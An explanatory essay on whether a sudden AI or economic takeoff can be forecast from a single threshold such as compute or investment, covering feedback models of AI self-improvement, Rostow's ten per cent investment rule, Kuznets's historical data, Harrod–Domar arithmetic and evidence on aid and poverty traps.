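# Can a sudden AI takeoff be forecast from one threshold, such as compute or investment?

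## What a threshold forecast claims

A threshold forecast predicts a sudden change in growth from the level of one measurable quantity. The best-known early examples come from economists, such as W. W. Rostow's 1950s rule that an economy takes off once investment passes ten per cent of national income. AI researchers have since made similar forecasts based on computing power and AI's share of GDP. Each predicts that soon after some input to growth or AI progress (investment, computation, research labour) passes a stated amount, output or AI capability will grow much faster. This is a strong claim because growth depends on many inputs and the forecast uses only one.

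The appeal of a single threshold is largely practical. Statistical offices publish investment figures years before anyone can tell whether growth has changed for good, and AI developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it begins. A single number also lets a forecaster compare Britain in 1800 with South Korea in 1960, or two AI models of quite different design. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that its researchers want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

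Governments can also use such numbers in reporting rules. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report several measures: the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of efficiency gains, and the split of research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They thought the stronger duties were most warranted for companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above "some meaningful threshold" of it, but they did not say how high that threshold should be.

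### Economic takeoff and AI takeoff

An economic takeoff is a lasting shift, within years or a few decades, from slow to much faster growth in output. An AI takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI contributes heavily to its own improvement. Forecasters have often used economic takeoff to measure AI takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, defined a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

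In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that either AI capability or economic growth can jump while the other rises gradually. In one of his scenarios, companies need several years to spread each new AI technology widely enough to affect world output, while AI research speeds up. By the time factories receive robots developed a few years earlier, far stronger systems already exist. Capabilities rise visibly over those years, but the effect on output comes only at the end, when annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period near 30 per cent. In his other scenario, a government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Capability jumps, but the AI is too expensive to do much for the economy, so output accelerates gradually. Both scenarios are invented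 and come without probabilities, but they show that a definition based on output can misdate an AI takeoff by years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more formally by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which produce things people pay for. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If AI systems become excellent at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, but stay mediocre at messier work, algorithms can improve at an accelerating rate with little effect on GDP. Chan and colleagues added that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology in general by much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

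An economic takeoff without an AI takeoff is easier to imagine. The Industrial Revolution was one, and firms could in principle also raise growth by putting existing AI systems to wide use while AI research continued at its old pace. A forecast of "takeoff" that doesn't specify which kind would be correct if either happened.

### Compute, effective compute and substitution

Compute is processing power, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Counting operations alone understates progress, because better algorithms get more out of each one. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026 at reaching the level of GPT-2,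 an early language model. By that estimate, a training run in 2026 has 700 times the effective compute of a 2019 run with the same number of operations. This is a simplification, because there is evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, no single factor fits runs of every size.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output. Economists often express it through a parameter, ρ, with the elasticity equal to 1/(1 − ρ). In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff used ρ = −0.5, a value from the economic settings Davidson thought most similar. That makes the elasticity about 0.67. Suppose research needs thinking and experiments in equal weight, with this elasticity between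 them. Unlimited thinking would then raise research output at most fourfold if the number of experiments stayed the same. A forecaster who tracked only the supply of thinking would miss this limit and badly overestimate research output.

### Three mechanisms behind similar curves

A **level threshold** is a tipping point between two stable states of an economy. Bose (2023), in *Growth, Poverty Trap and Escape*, built an example from the Solow model, the standard account of how an economy accumulates capital. In that model, people save and invest part of their output each period, while wear and population growth reduce capital per person. Bose changed only the saving rate, making it about 10 per cent of output for poor people and about 20 per cent for rich people, with a steep climb in between. With the values she chose, capital per person can settle at 1.089 or 3.431 (in arbitrary units),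 and the tipping point is 1.931.

In her equation, an economy that starts with capital of 1.8 saves about 12.6 per cent of its output. In the first step it invests 1.67 and loses 1.80, so its capital shrinks, its saving rate drops, and its capital eventually falls to 1.089. An economy that starts at 2.1 invests about 2.29 and loses 2.10, so its capital grows, its saving rate rises, and its capital climbs to 3.431, where it stops. A small difference in starting capital determines where each economy ends up. Crossing this sort of threshold brings a period of fast growth and a permanently higher level of capital, but any growth after that has to come from better technology.

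The tipping point also moves. When Bose lowered the technology parameter from 10.5 to 9.09, only the poor state remained; at 12.12, only the rich state did. A country could therefore leave the trap by improving its methods, without any additional capital, and a forecaster's estimate of the threshold in one decade could be wrong in the next. The best evidence for such tipping points comes from households rather than national economies. In an experiment in Bangladesh that Bose describes, Balboni and colleagues followed about 6,000 households, whose capital was mainly cows, and gave livestock to a random selection of the poor ones. Over eleven years, the households that the gift lifted above a certain level of assets kept accumulating, while those still below it did not escape poverty. Few households sat near the dividing line, which is what two stable states should produce. Bose grants that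 economists still dispute whether whole economies behave like this.

**Feedback condition.** The second mechanism concerns how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. Economists commonly write the growth of technology as

g = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of the algorithms. g is the growth rate of A, R is the research input (roughly, the amount of research effort), and c is a constant that sets the scale. If R doubles, g is multiplied by 2^λ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect, because λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Each doubling of A divides g by 2^β, which Ord calls the "fishing-out" effect, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

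Take λ = 0.5 and β = 1. When technology doubles, growth halves, and a society that wants to keep the old pace has to quadruple its research. Now let AI do the research, so that a doubling of A also doubles R. Each doubling of technology then multiplies growth by 2^(λ−β), which with these values is about 0.71. Progress slows down even though the machines are improving themselves. Swap the two values and the same step multiplies growth by about 1.41, so progress speeds up. The change from one behaviour to the other comes where λ equals β, or in other words where the returns ratio r = λ/β passes 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

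Cunningham and colleagues state the condition generally, in terms of the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing technology, counting every route by which existing technology affects new improvements. The condition doesn't specify a number of researchers or chips, or an amount of money. If the elasticity is below 1, growth fizzles out unless someone keeps adding inputs. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. The elasticity can change as research proceeds, so an acceleration may start and then stall when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the existence of a loop from better AI to better AI research "supplies no growth law by itself", because energy, data, hardware or human decisions may limit the loop.

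People confuse levels with feedback. The mathematician I. J. Good held in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, since it could design better machines. That is a level threshold, with machine ability as the input. Cunningham and colleagues objected that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. In the terms above, they are right, because reaching Good's level leads to an explosion only if the feedback condition also holds.

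**Smooth acceleration.** Growth can also speed up without a threshold. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to its size. A quantity that follows this rule, starting at 1 and growing at 1 per cent a year, doubles in 50 years, again in the next 25, and again in the next 12.5, and would reach infinity in year 100. (In reality some limit takes over first, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects actual infinities.) On a graph the curve looks flat for decades and then shoots up. Someone could take the level of investment, or of anything else, around year 90 and call it the threshold, even though the growth rule has been the same since year 1. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where each point on the face is only slightly higher than its neighbour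 but the face is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Smooth acceleration and the feedback condition rely on the same mathematics. But in Kremer's account the feedback was strong enough all along, whereas forecasters of an AI takeoff expect it to become strong enough once machines take over enough of the research.

The long-run effect of a one-off gift would distinguish the mechanisms. In Bose's economy, raising capital from 1.8 to 2.0 changes the final state, but raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 does not. Under smooth acceleration, a gift helps at any starting level. If the imaginary quantity starts at 1.1 instead of 1, it reaches infinity sooner, around year 91. Where feedback is too weak, a head start in technology gradually fades. The Bangladesh study could use this method because it had thousands of households. Nobody can do the same with whole economies or the AI industry, so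 forecasters mostly have to work from the historical record.

### The tests for each case

It matters a great deal whether a forecaster stated the threshold in advance. After a takeoff, a forecaster can always find a number that fits, as the smooth curve shows, and can choose the input as freely as the level.

A threshold may also be necessary for a takeoff without being sufficient, and writers often confuse the two. It is necessary if no takeoff happens below it, and sufficient if every case above it takes off. In a model of capital accumulation from *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025), capital always dwindles to nothing below a computed threshold of about 0.0887. It also dwindles to nothing on some paths that start slightly above the threshold, so starting above 0.0887 doesn't guarantee escape.

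A threshold's record consists of hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a case that passed the threshold and took off, a miss is a takeoff that happened without passing it, and a false alarm is a case that passed it but did not take off. Scholars who study only successful takeoffs will never find false alarms. Suppose twenty countries pass some level of investment, five of them take off, and no other country does. Every country that took off had passed the level, but a forecaster who predicted takeoff for all twenty would have been wrong three times out of four. Counting is harder for AI, which has only one short history, so AI forecasts depend much more on the mechanism.

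Finally, the input has to cause the takeoff, not result from it. In Bose's model, people save a larger share of their income as they get richer, so a high investment rate may be a result of growth that has already begun. Kokotajlo raises the same objection to predicting AI from world output, which he likens to predicting fossil fuel use from the temperature record. AI spending and AI progress probably increase each other, since better systems bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Knowing which came first helps but does not settle which caused the other, because investors who expect a boom spend ahead of it, and their spending may then precede a takeoff that it did not cause.

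## Rostow's rule that investment must pass ten per cent of income

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow developed his theory of takeoff in the 1950s, while he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His first definition, from a 1952 book quoted in *Historical growth modelling*, included no number. He called a takeoff an increase in "the volume and productivity of investment" that produces a lasting rise in real income per person. He wrote a fuller account, *The take-off into self-sustained growth*, for MIT's Center for International Studies in June 1955, and published a journal article under the same title in March 1956. His book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) then brought the theory to a much wider public.

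### The three conditions

In the book, Rostow sorted every society into one of five stages. The first is the traditional society, which has a ceiling on output per person because it either lacks modern science or does not apply it regularly. In the second stage, people build railways and found banks, and a central government strong enough to run the whole country usually takes power. Takeoff is the third stage, in which growth becomes the economy's normal condition. The fourth is a long "drive to maturity", as modern technology spreads to most industries, and the fifth is an age of mass consumption.

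In his article *The Stages of Economic Growth*, which has the same title as the book, Rostow (1959) allowed about two decades for takeoff, a comparatively short period. Because industrial booms can die out, he wanted an interval long enough for an economy to suffer a shock and resume growing. Economists who adopted the term usually allow two or three decades.

During a takeoff, Rostow wrote, investment may rise from about 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more. In the next stage, the drive to maturity, a country steadily invests between 10 and 20 per cent, and some later summaries mistakenly give those figures for the takeoff. He dated Britain's takeoff to the two decades after 1783, those of France and the United States to the decades before 1860, Germany's to the third quarter of the nineteenth century, Japan's to the last quarter, and Russia's and Canada's to the 25 years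 or so before 1914. He thought India and China had begun theirs in the 1950s, as he was writing.

Rostow's formal definition, which Deaver (1970) quotes in full in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, has three parts. Productive investment must rise from 5 per cent or less to over 10 per cent of national income or net national product (output after replacing worn-out capital). One or more large manufacturing sectors must grow quickly. The country must also have, or quickly acquire, political and social institutions that exploit the new growth and keep it going. The fast-growing sectors differ from case to case. In his 1959 article, Rostow named cotton textiles for Britain, railways for countries including Germany and Russia, and timber and railways for Sweden.

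Since a takeoff needs all three, Rostow can't have thought investment was sufficient by itself. He also named exceptions in advance. He explained that Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 could invest more than 5 per cent of income before takeoff because they first needed expensive railways and similar works, and foreigners usually put up much of the money.

The third condition makes the theory hard to test, though. It requires institutions that give growth an "on-going character", and the surest sign of such institutions is that growth continues. If a country passed 10 per cent and then stagnated, a defender could always reply that its institutions had fallen short. Without an independent measure of institutions, nobody can show that the full set of conditions gave a false alarm, and a forecaster can't use it to tell in advance whether a country that passes 10 per cent will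 stagnate. The investment figure is the only part precise enough to be proved wrong, which is probably why the critics concentrated on it.

### The arithmetic behind five and ten

The two percentages make sense in the growth model that most development economists used in the 1950s, which Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had devised separately. Its central assumption is that an economy needs a fixed amount of new capital, v, to produce one more unit of output a year. Economists call v the incremental capital–output ratio. If v is 3.5, $3.50 of new machines and buildings adds $1 to output in every later year.

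Write Y for a year's output and I for net investment, the amount by which the capital stock grows. The extra output is then I/v. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate:

g = (I/Y) / v

Growth equals the investment rate divided by the capital–output ratio. If that ratio is 3.5, an economy that invests 5 per cent of its income grows by 1.43 per cent a year, and one that invests 10 per cent grows by 2.86 per cent. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person rises by about 0.43 per cent a year in the first economy and 1.86 per cent in the second. It would then take about 160 years to double in the first and about 38 in the second.

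So doubling investment more than quadruples growth in income per person. This is because the economy in this example has to invest 3.5 per cent of its income just to equip the additional people, and only the remainder raises income per person. When investment goes from 5 to 10 per cent, that remainder goes from 1.5 to 6.5 per cent. Deaver gives the same explanation for why Rostow's percentages matter, saying that in many countries 5 per cent does little more than offset population growth, whereas 10 per cent seems enough for a satisfactory rise in income per person.

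But growth rises in a straight line with investment, so nothing special happens at 10 per cent. Each additional percentage point of investment adds 0.29 points of growth, whether it is the sixth or the eleventh. The only threshold is the break-even rate of 3.5 per cent, below which income per person falls, and it rises with population growth. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, the break-even rate is 8.75 per cent, and a country that invests 10 per cent of its income raises income per person by only 0.36 per cent a year. By this arithmetic, a single figure can't suit both a country with slow population growth and one with fast growth.

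The result also depends on v staying the same while investment doubles. If v doubled too, growth wouldn't change. Rostow's 1952 definition allowed for this, since it required a rise in both investment and the "productivity of investment", which is roughly 1/v. The ten per cent rule keeps the requirement for more investment, but retains the requirement for higher productivity only in the word "productive".

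Robert Solow's model, which Bose adapted, drops the fixed ratio. Solow assumed that each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Suppose the economy in the example has capital worth 3.5 years of output, and its growth of 1.43 per cent comes from 1 per cent more people and 0.43 per cent better technology. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capital, with nothing else changed, raises output by a third of 1 per cent, a common textbook value.

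Now investment doubles to 10 per cent of income. The capital stock starts to grow by 2.86 per cent a year instead of 1.43, but only a third of that increase carries over to output growth. Output growth rises to about 1.9 per cent, and growth per person to about 0.9 per cent, half of what the Harrod–Domar formula gives. The extra growth then fades because capital is growing faster than output, so the same 10 per cent of income adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the stock. Growth stops slowing when capital is worth seven years of output, because 10 divided by 7 is 1.43, the growth rate the economy started with. People are by then about 41 per cent richer than they would have been without the extra investment, but their incomes grow no faster than before.

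The boost to growth fades slowly. With these numbers the capital–output ratio takes more than seventy years to get halfway from 3.5 to 7, so someone who watched for only two or three decades would see faster growth under either model and could easily take it for a permanent change. Solow's model rules out growth that sustains itself because investment is high. Lasting faster growth requires technology to improve faster, which the investment rate doesn't measure. Rostow would probably have agreed, since in *Some General Reflections on Capital Formation and Economic Growth* he treated the growth of output as depending on the size and quality of the workforce as well as on the capital stock.

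### What investment did during the takeoffs

Simon Kuznets, a Harvard economist, made the most direct test. In 1961 he brought together the long-run estimates of investment that he and researchers in several other countries had compiled. Rostow had given approximate takeoff dates for thirteen countries, and later periods in Kuznets's series covered seven of them. Deaver sets the figures beside Rostow's dates. Most are net investment as a share of net national product:

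| Country | Rostow's takeoff | Investment rate | First reached 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40; 5.5% in 1740–70; 6.5% in 1770–1800 | 1860–69 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 8.4% in 1851–60; 11.6% in 1871–80 | 1871–80 at the latest |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | 5.5% in the 1860s | 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96 | after the First World War |
| Argentina | from 1935 | well above 10% for most of 1900–30; below 10% in the 1930s and the Second World War; 11.5% in 1945–54 | by 1900 |

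The other two countries are Canada, where investment moved much as Rostow's theory suggests, and the United States, where the series begins in 1869, nine years after the supposed end of the takeoff.

Britain is the most important case, because it industrialised first and because no other country has estimates from so long before its takeoff. Its investment rate did rise in the late eighteenth century, but only by about one percentage point between the middle of the century and the decades that include most of Rostow's takeoff. The change that he fitted into twenty years seems to have taken about a hundred. (The figures before 1800 cover England and Wales and the later ones the whole United Kingdom, though a change of coverage is unlikely to account for a gap of sixty years.)

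The mismatch is worse in Rostow's later stages. He expected a country to invest 10 to 20 per cent of its income during the drive to maturity. His 1959 article dated the end of that stage, technological maturity, to 1850 in Britain and 1930 in Sweden. On Kuznets's figures, Britain completed the stage without reaching 10 per cent, and Sweden reached it only around the time the stage ended.

The German figures fit the theory better. Germany's investment rate rose by 3.2 percentage points in about twenty years, and at that pace a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take roughly thirty. That is longer than the 23 years Rostow allowed but within the two or three decades that other economists accept. However, the series starts at 8.4 per cent, so it doesn't show when German investment stood at 5 per cent or how quickly it rose from there.

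Rostow's rule would have given a false alarm for Argentina. By his dating, the country invested well over 10 per cent of its income for most of three decades without a takeoff, then began one in the decade when its investment fell below 10 per cent. Rostow treated Argentina as an exception only for the years before 1914 and explained it by the cost of railways and ports, which works less well as an explanation for the 1920s.

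Across the seven countries, the 10 per cent threshold produced two hits (Germany and Canada), three misses (Britain, Sweden and Japan) and one false alarm, and the remaining country had no usable data. Someone who waited for investment to pass 10 per cent would not have recognised the Industrial Revolution until the 1860s. The rule did poorly even as a necessary condition, which was the most that Rostow claimed for it.

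Rostow had called the 10 per cent rate a "familiar (but essentially tautological)" way to define a takeoff, meaning that it is true by definition. A defender of the rule could use that definition to move Britain's takeoff to the 1860s, when investment reached 10 per cent, but then no evidence could contradict the rule. If Britain took off in 1783, as Rostow held, the rule is an ordinary claim about history, and Kuznets's figures count against it. Rostow could keep both the definition and the British date only if those figures were badly off.

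Kuznets said that his evidence was "not conclusive", because for some of the takeoffs there were no figures at all. For Sweden he had only gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out capital, so the net figure relies on a rule of thumb that net investment is 60 per cent of gross. Another economist, A. K. Cairncross, complained that the relevant data came from about a dozen countries and were, until recent times, "highly imperfect" even for those. Still, Kuznets found no sign that the investment rate had doubled, or that output had accelerated sharply, as the doubling implied. Better data would not answer his other objection, that much of what Rostow credited to the takeoff had already happened in the preconditions stage, which left it unclear what set the takeoff apart.

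Gaps in the record could even have created the impression of a takeoff. Hagen (1959), in *Economic Structure and Economic Growth*, suspected that income per person had begun to rise gradually and then gradually sped up in every long-settled country. Statistics usually begin when growth is already under way, so a historian who has no earlier figures can easily mistake the start of the record for the start of growth. Hagen offered this as a guess for others to check. The British investment series fits gradual acceleration well, rising from 4 to 5.5, 6.5 and eventually 10 per cent with no sudden jump.

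### Poor countries in place of the past

Because historical data were missing, Deaver compared countries at different levels of development, reasoning that they could stand in for one country at different dates. By the late 1960s the United Nations had published comparable national accounts for many countries. Some covered all seventeen years from 1950 to 1966, nearly the length of one of Rostow's takeoffs. If Rostow was right, the countries whose investment share was doubling should cluster near the poor end of the scale, where takeoffs would be happening.

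Deaver took the scale from a ranking by Magdi El-Kammash, which sorted 49 countries into five groups by infant mortality, illiteracy, the share of agriculture in output, and investment as a share of output in 1955. Investment data were available for 46 of them, which held about 37 per cent of the world's population. Deaver calculated how much each country's investment share would change over twenty years at its trend rate, counted the countries in which it at least doubled, and compared the five groups. He did the same for government consumption, as a proxy for Rostow's institutions, although he conceded that the match was imprecise. He said only that the results "seem to cast additional light" on the theory, and on the takeoff stage in particular.

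One weakness of the design is that it uses investment both in ranking countries and in measuring the later rise, which affects any count it produces. A country that happened to invest little in 1955 would rank lower as a result, and would then show a strong rise if its investment returned to normal. Some of the clustering of big increases at the poor end could therefore come from the ranking itself.

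Deaver also measured gross investment, while Rostow's percentages refer to net. Suppose that replacing worn-out capital takes an amount equal to 6 per cent of net output. A country whose net investment rises from 5 to 10 per cent then raises its gross investment from about 10 to about 15 per cent of gross output. It has done exactly what Rostow described, yet Deaver's test would not count it as a doubling. (If net investment is always 60 per cent of gross, as Kuznets sometimes assumed, the two double together and the problem disappears.)

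More fundamentally, a rising investment share in a poor country does not show that a takeoff is happening. Testing whether the rule predicts anything would require following the same countries to see whether those whose investment doubled then grew permanently faster. Deaver's seventeen years were too few for that, but economists have since been able to use much longer records of growth after 1950.

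### Whether investment came first

Even if Rostow's dates had matched the investment figures perfectly, the match would not have shown whether investment caused growth or growth caused investment. The Harrod–Domar formula can't settle this either, because it can be rearranged so that the investment rate equals v times the growth rate. If new technology makes an economy grow by 2.86 per cent a year, and each additional unit of output needs 3.5 units of capital, businesses will have to invest 10 per cent of income to keep up. The formula gives the same figures when the investment causes the growth.

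Rostow's account of a takeoff leans towards the second. In *The Take-Off*, the book's chapter on this stage, he wrote that a takeoff usually starts with a sharp stimulus, such as a political revolution, that changes who holds power and how people invest. New industries then expand and make large profits, and their owners put much of the money into new plant. He added that the growth of these industries shifts income to people who save a lot and lend to modern businesses. The national investment rate rises during this process, some time after cotton mills or railways have begun to grow. In the 1959 article he called the 10 per cent rate "a result" of takeoff and one of its main signs.

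Many readers still took the rule the other way round. Deaver describes Albert Fishlow's criticism of Rostow. Fishlow, a Berkeley economist, found two theories in Rostow's work and no explanation of how they fitted together. In one, a few leading industries pull the rest of the economy along, and the problem is finding profitable investments. In the other, essentially the Harrod–Domar model, a shortage of savings holds the economy back until the savings rate jumps. Fishlow thought that the second theory had failed and that the first still had much to offer, but he doubted some of Rostow's examples. American firms began to build locomotives soon after the first railways opened, but almost all had grown out of machine shops that already served textile mills and steamboats, so the railway had not created the machinery industry.

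Rostow answered these critics in *The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, a memoir he wrote in the early 1980s. He denied that there were two theories. The leading industries raised the investment rate, he said, and higher investment and incomes then increased demand for what those industries made. If he could write the book again, he would begin with a point he had published in 1963, that net investment high enough to outpace population growth is at least as much a result of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of growth. He thought he had been misunderstood partly because economists who used the Harrod–Domar model were accustomed to treating the investment rate as an independent variable and treated his the same way.

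This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves the rule with little value as a forecast. An effect can still be a useful early sign if it appears promptly, as a fever does with an infection. In Germany and Canada, investment rose during the takeoff or close to it, so it might have been a useful sign there. In Britain, it passed 10 per cent about sixty years after the takeoff had ended, far too late to be a warning. Investment can also be high for some other reason, as in Argentina, without the growth that the rule predicts.

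At a 1960 International Economic Association conference in Konstanz, Solow also pressed Rostow for what any model of takeoff would need: rules of behaviour, parameters (the fixed numbers in the equations) and initial conditions. Rostow replied that the problem might have no solution, because growth comes out of economic, social and political changes that affect one another. His partial answer was that a takeoff requires "a certain minimum quantum" of roads, railways and similar works, and then business people who put new methods to use. This is another level threshold, and a more plausible one than the ten per cent rule, but nobody could use it to make a forecast because Rostow gave no number for it.

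Hagen, Rostow's colleague at MIT, went further and thought that economists were wrong to emphasise capital rather than technological progress. He argued that poor countries could save enough to begin growing, because their incomes were very unequal and the rich spent a good deal on luxuries. Once people had the motives to innovate, the capital would follow. He presented these as hypotheses, and treated as a separate question whether more capital from outside would speed up growth in a country where the other conditions already held. He thought it might well do so, though this would be hard to test.

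That distinction mattered for foreign aid. Rostow and his MIT colleagues spent most of the 1950s urging the American government to give more development aid, and President Kennedy took up the cause in 1961. Rostow recalled that the idea of takeoff suggested poor countries would eventually sustain their own growth and stop needing cheap loans. Foreign money could supply the missing 5 per cent of income if low investment was holding these countries back, but if investment was mostly a result of growth, the money might raise the investment rate without starting a takeoff.

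## Aid, investment and growth accelerations since 1950

The belief that foreign money could start a takeoff is older than Rostow's theory. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that Eastern and south-eastern Europe needed large investments in many industries at once, partly funded from abroad, because private investors would not make them on their own. Economists later called this a "big push" and recommended it for poor countries in general. The idea assumes that there is a level threshold in a country's capital, past which growth continues without further help. Researchers now have annual figures since the 1950s for more than a hundred countries, including many that never took off, so they can count false alarms. Kuznets could hardly do this with seven countries.

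### Why a country might need a minimum of capital

A factory's workers spend most of their wages on goods that other firms make. Each new factory therefore enlarges the market for those firms, but its owner earns nothing from their extra sales. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny formally modeled this argument in 1989.

In a much simpler version with invented numbers, a modern factory costs $100 million a year to run. It sells $70 million of goods a year if it is the only one, and another $10 million for every other factory in the country. The first investor would lose $30 million a year, so nobody builds. With four factories, each breaks even, and with ten, each makes $60 million a year. If a donor paid for five, private investors would want to build the sixth, and the country would industrialise. If the donor paid for three, all three would lose money and eventually close.

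Jeffrey Sachs, who directed the United Nations' Millennium Project, revived the big push in his book *The End of Poverty* (2005). Two of the reasons he gave for poor countries getting stuck concern capital. People near subsistence save too little to replace worn-out capital and equip a growing population, the kind of trap Bose modelled. Capital may also be of little use until there is enough of it. Easterly's *Reliving the 50s* (2006) repeats Sachs's example of a road that is half impassable because bridges are missing. Repairing the road doubles its usable length but much more than doubles its value.

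Both reasons fit into Solow's model. Write k for capital per person, f(k) for output per person, s for the saving rate, and d for the share of capital that a country must replace each year because of wear and population growth. Capital per person then changes each year by

s·f(k) − d·k

With a constant saving rate and diminishing returns, the first term is larger when k is small and the second when k is large, so every country with the same s, f and d ends up equally rich. A trap exists only if the first term falls below the second at low k and rises above it again at a higher k, which is the threshold. That can happen if people start to save much more at some middle income, or if output jumps once the bridges are in place.

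Which of the two reasons is right matters for aid. If poor countries only lack savings, capital should earn a high return there. Easterly calculated how high, assuming that output rises with the two-thirds power of capital, including education. The return on capital is then inversely proportional to the square root of income. Income in the richest country is about 64 times that in the poorest, so capital should earn eight times as much in the poorest. Money and skilled workers should therefore move to poor countries, but on the whole they move to rich ones.

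Increasing returns avoid this difficulty, because capital earns little below the threshold. But then aid that stops short of the threshold achieves nothing lasting.

Aart Kraay and Claudio Raddatz tested both explanations in 2005. They pointed out that a saving trap requires an S-shaped curve, like Bose's, in which saving barely rises with income at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Easterly reports that they found no such curve in the data on saving and income per person, and no sign of the increasing returns. Their result doesn't conflict with the experiment in Bangladesh, since a household without a cow can be stuck in poverty while its country grows.

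### From a growth target to an aid target

Aid agencies usually used the Harrod–Domar formula to decide how much money to ask for. An economist chose a growth target, multiplied it by the capital–output ratio to get the investment required, and subtracted what the country could finance on its own. Donors then often filled the remaining "financing gap". For example, with a growth target of 5 per cent and a ratio of 3.5, a country must invest 17.5 per cent of its income. If it can finance 11 per cent, the gap is 6.5 per cent of income.

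Easterly, in *The ghost of financing gap*, a World Bank paper of 1997, traced how this method survived for more than forty years in aid work after the model had supposedly died. Hussain, of the African Development Bank, put the share of the World Bank's country economists who still used it at more than 90 per cent. (The two men whose names it carries may not deserve the blame. Boianovsky, who went back to their writings, found no evidence that Harrod or Domar had endorsed the investment rule.)

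The financing gap and the poverty trap are often combined, but they make conflicting assumptions about what each dollar achieves. The gap calculation assumes that every dollar of investment adds the same amount of growth, so half the aid closes half the gap. In a trap, the first dollars have no lasting effect, and nearly all the benefit comes from those that carry the country over the threshold. Sachs nevertheless wanted each poor country to calculate a financing gap for its Millennium Development Goals, the targets the United Nations had set for 2015.

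Easterly tested the two predictions the calculation depends on: that aid raises investment one for one, and that growth rises in a fixed proportion to investment, even in the short run. The data contradicted both. *Basic Growth Models*, a set of lecture notes that summarises his results, reports that aid and investment rose together in only 17 of 88 countries, and that only six of those passed the one-for-one test.

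*Solow Versus Harrod-Domar* (Dalgaard and Erickson, 2006) redoes the aid calculation for sub-Saharan Africa with Solow's model instead of the Harrod–Domar formula. It concludes that the aid then on offer would not be enough to meet the first Millennium Goal, on poverty, unless productivity grew faster or Africans themselves saved and invested much more.

### Whether the poorest countries stayed poor

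The first World Bank mission went to Colombia in 1951 and recommended action on all fronts to break the "vicious circle of poverty", after which growth could sustain itself. But Colombia's income per person had already been growing at a respectable 1.6 per cent a year for half a century. Over the next fifty years it grew at 1.7 per cent a year.

In *Reliving the '50s*, the first version of his paper, Easterly (2005) looked for such traps across the world. He took the economic historian Angus Maddison's income figures for 137 countries, left out communist economies and Gulf oil producers, and ranked the rest by income per person in 1950. If the poorest fifth had been in a trap, their incomes should have stayed flat, but they multiplied by 2.25 between 1950 and 2001, against 2.47 for everyone else. That is about 1.6 per cent a year compared with 1.7 or 1.8, a difference small enough to be chance.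 Botswana, the fourth poorest country in 1950, became thirteen times richer, while Chad did not grow and the Democratic Republic of the Congo got poorer.

Easterly tested whether aid had helped the poorest countries grow by splitting them into two halves according to how much they received. Aid averaged 7.5 per cent of GDP in one half and 21.3 per cent in the other, but the half that received more grew only 0.1 percentage points a year faster. This comparison could understate the benefit of aid, because donors may give more to countries that are doing badly. Easterly acknowledged the problem and pointed to studies that tried to correct for it and still found no reliable effect of aid on growth.

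His most quoted figures cover 22 African countries with good data on public investment. Between 1970 and 1994 their governments invested $342 billion and received $187 billion in aid, and growth in output per person was zero. That lack of growth is hard to reconcile with the promise of a sudden jump in productivity, although nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and $187 billion comes to only about $340 million per country per year.

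Part of the reason may be that much of the investment was wasted. Easterly, Devarajan and Pack (2003), in *Low Investment is not the Constraint on African Development*, found no evidence that either public or private investment in Africa was productive, unless they included Botswana. Rostow's condition called for "productive" investment, but spending statistics don't measure whether investment is productive.

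### How many countries took off

Easterly also searched for takeoffs directly. He defined one as a move from growth between -0.5 and 0.5 per cent a year to growth above 1.5 per cent in the next period, with no later period below 1.5 per cent. He excluded countries whose income had been falling faster than 0.5 per cent a year, because part of their later growth would only be recovery. The periods were mostly 25 to 50 years long, and their boundaries were dates for which Maddison had data. Easterly says he chose this rule in advance, without trying any others first.

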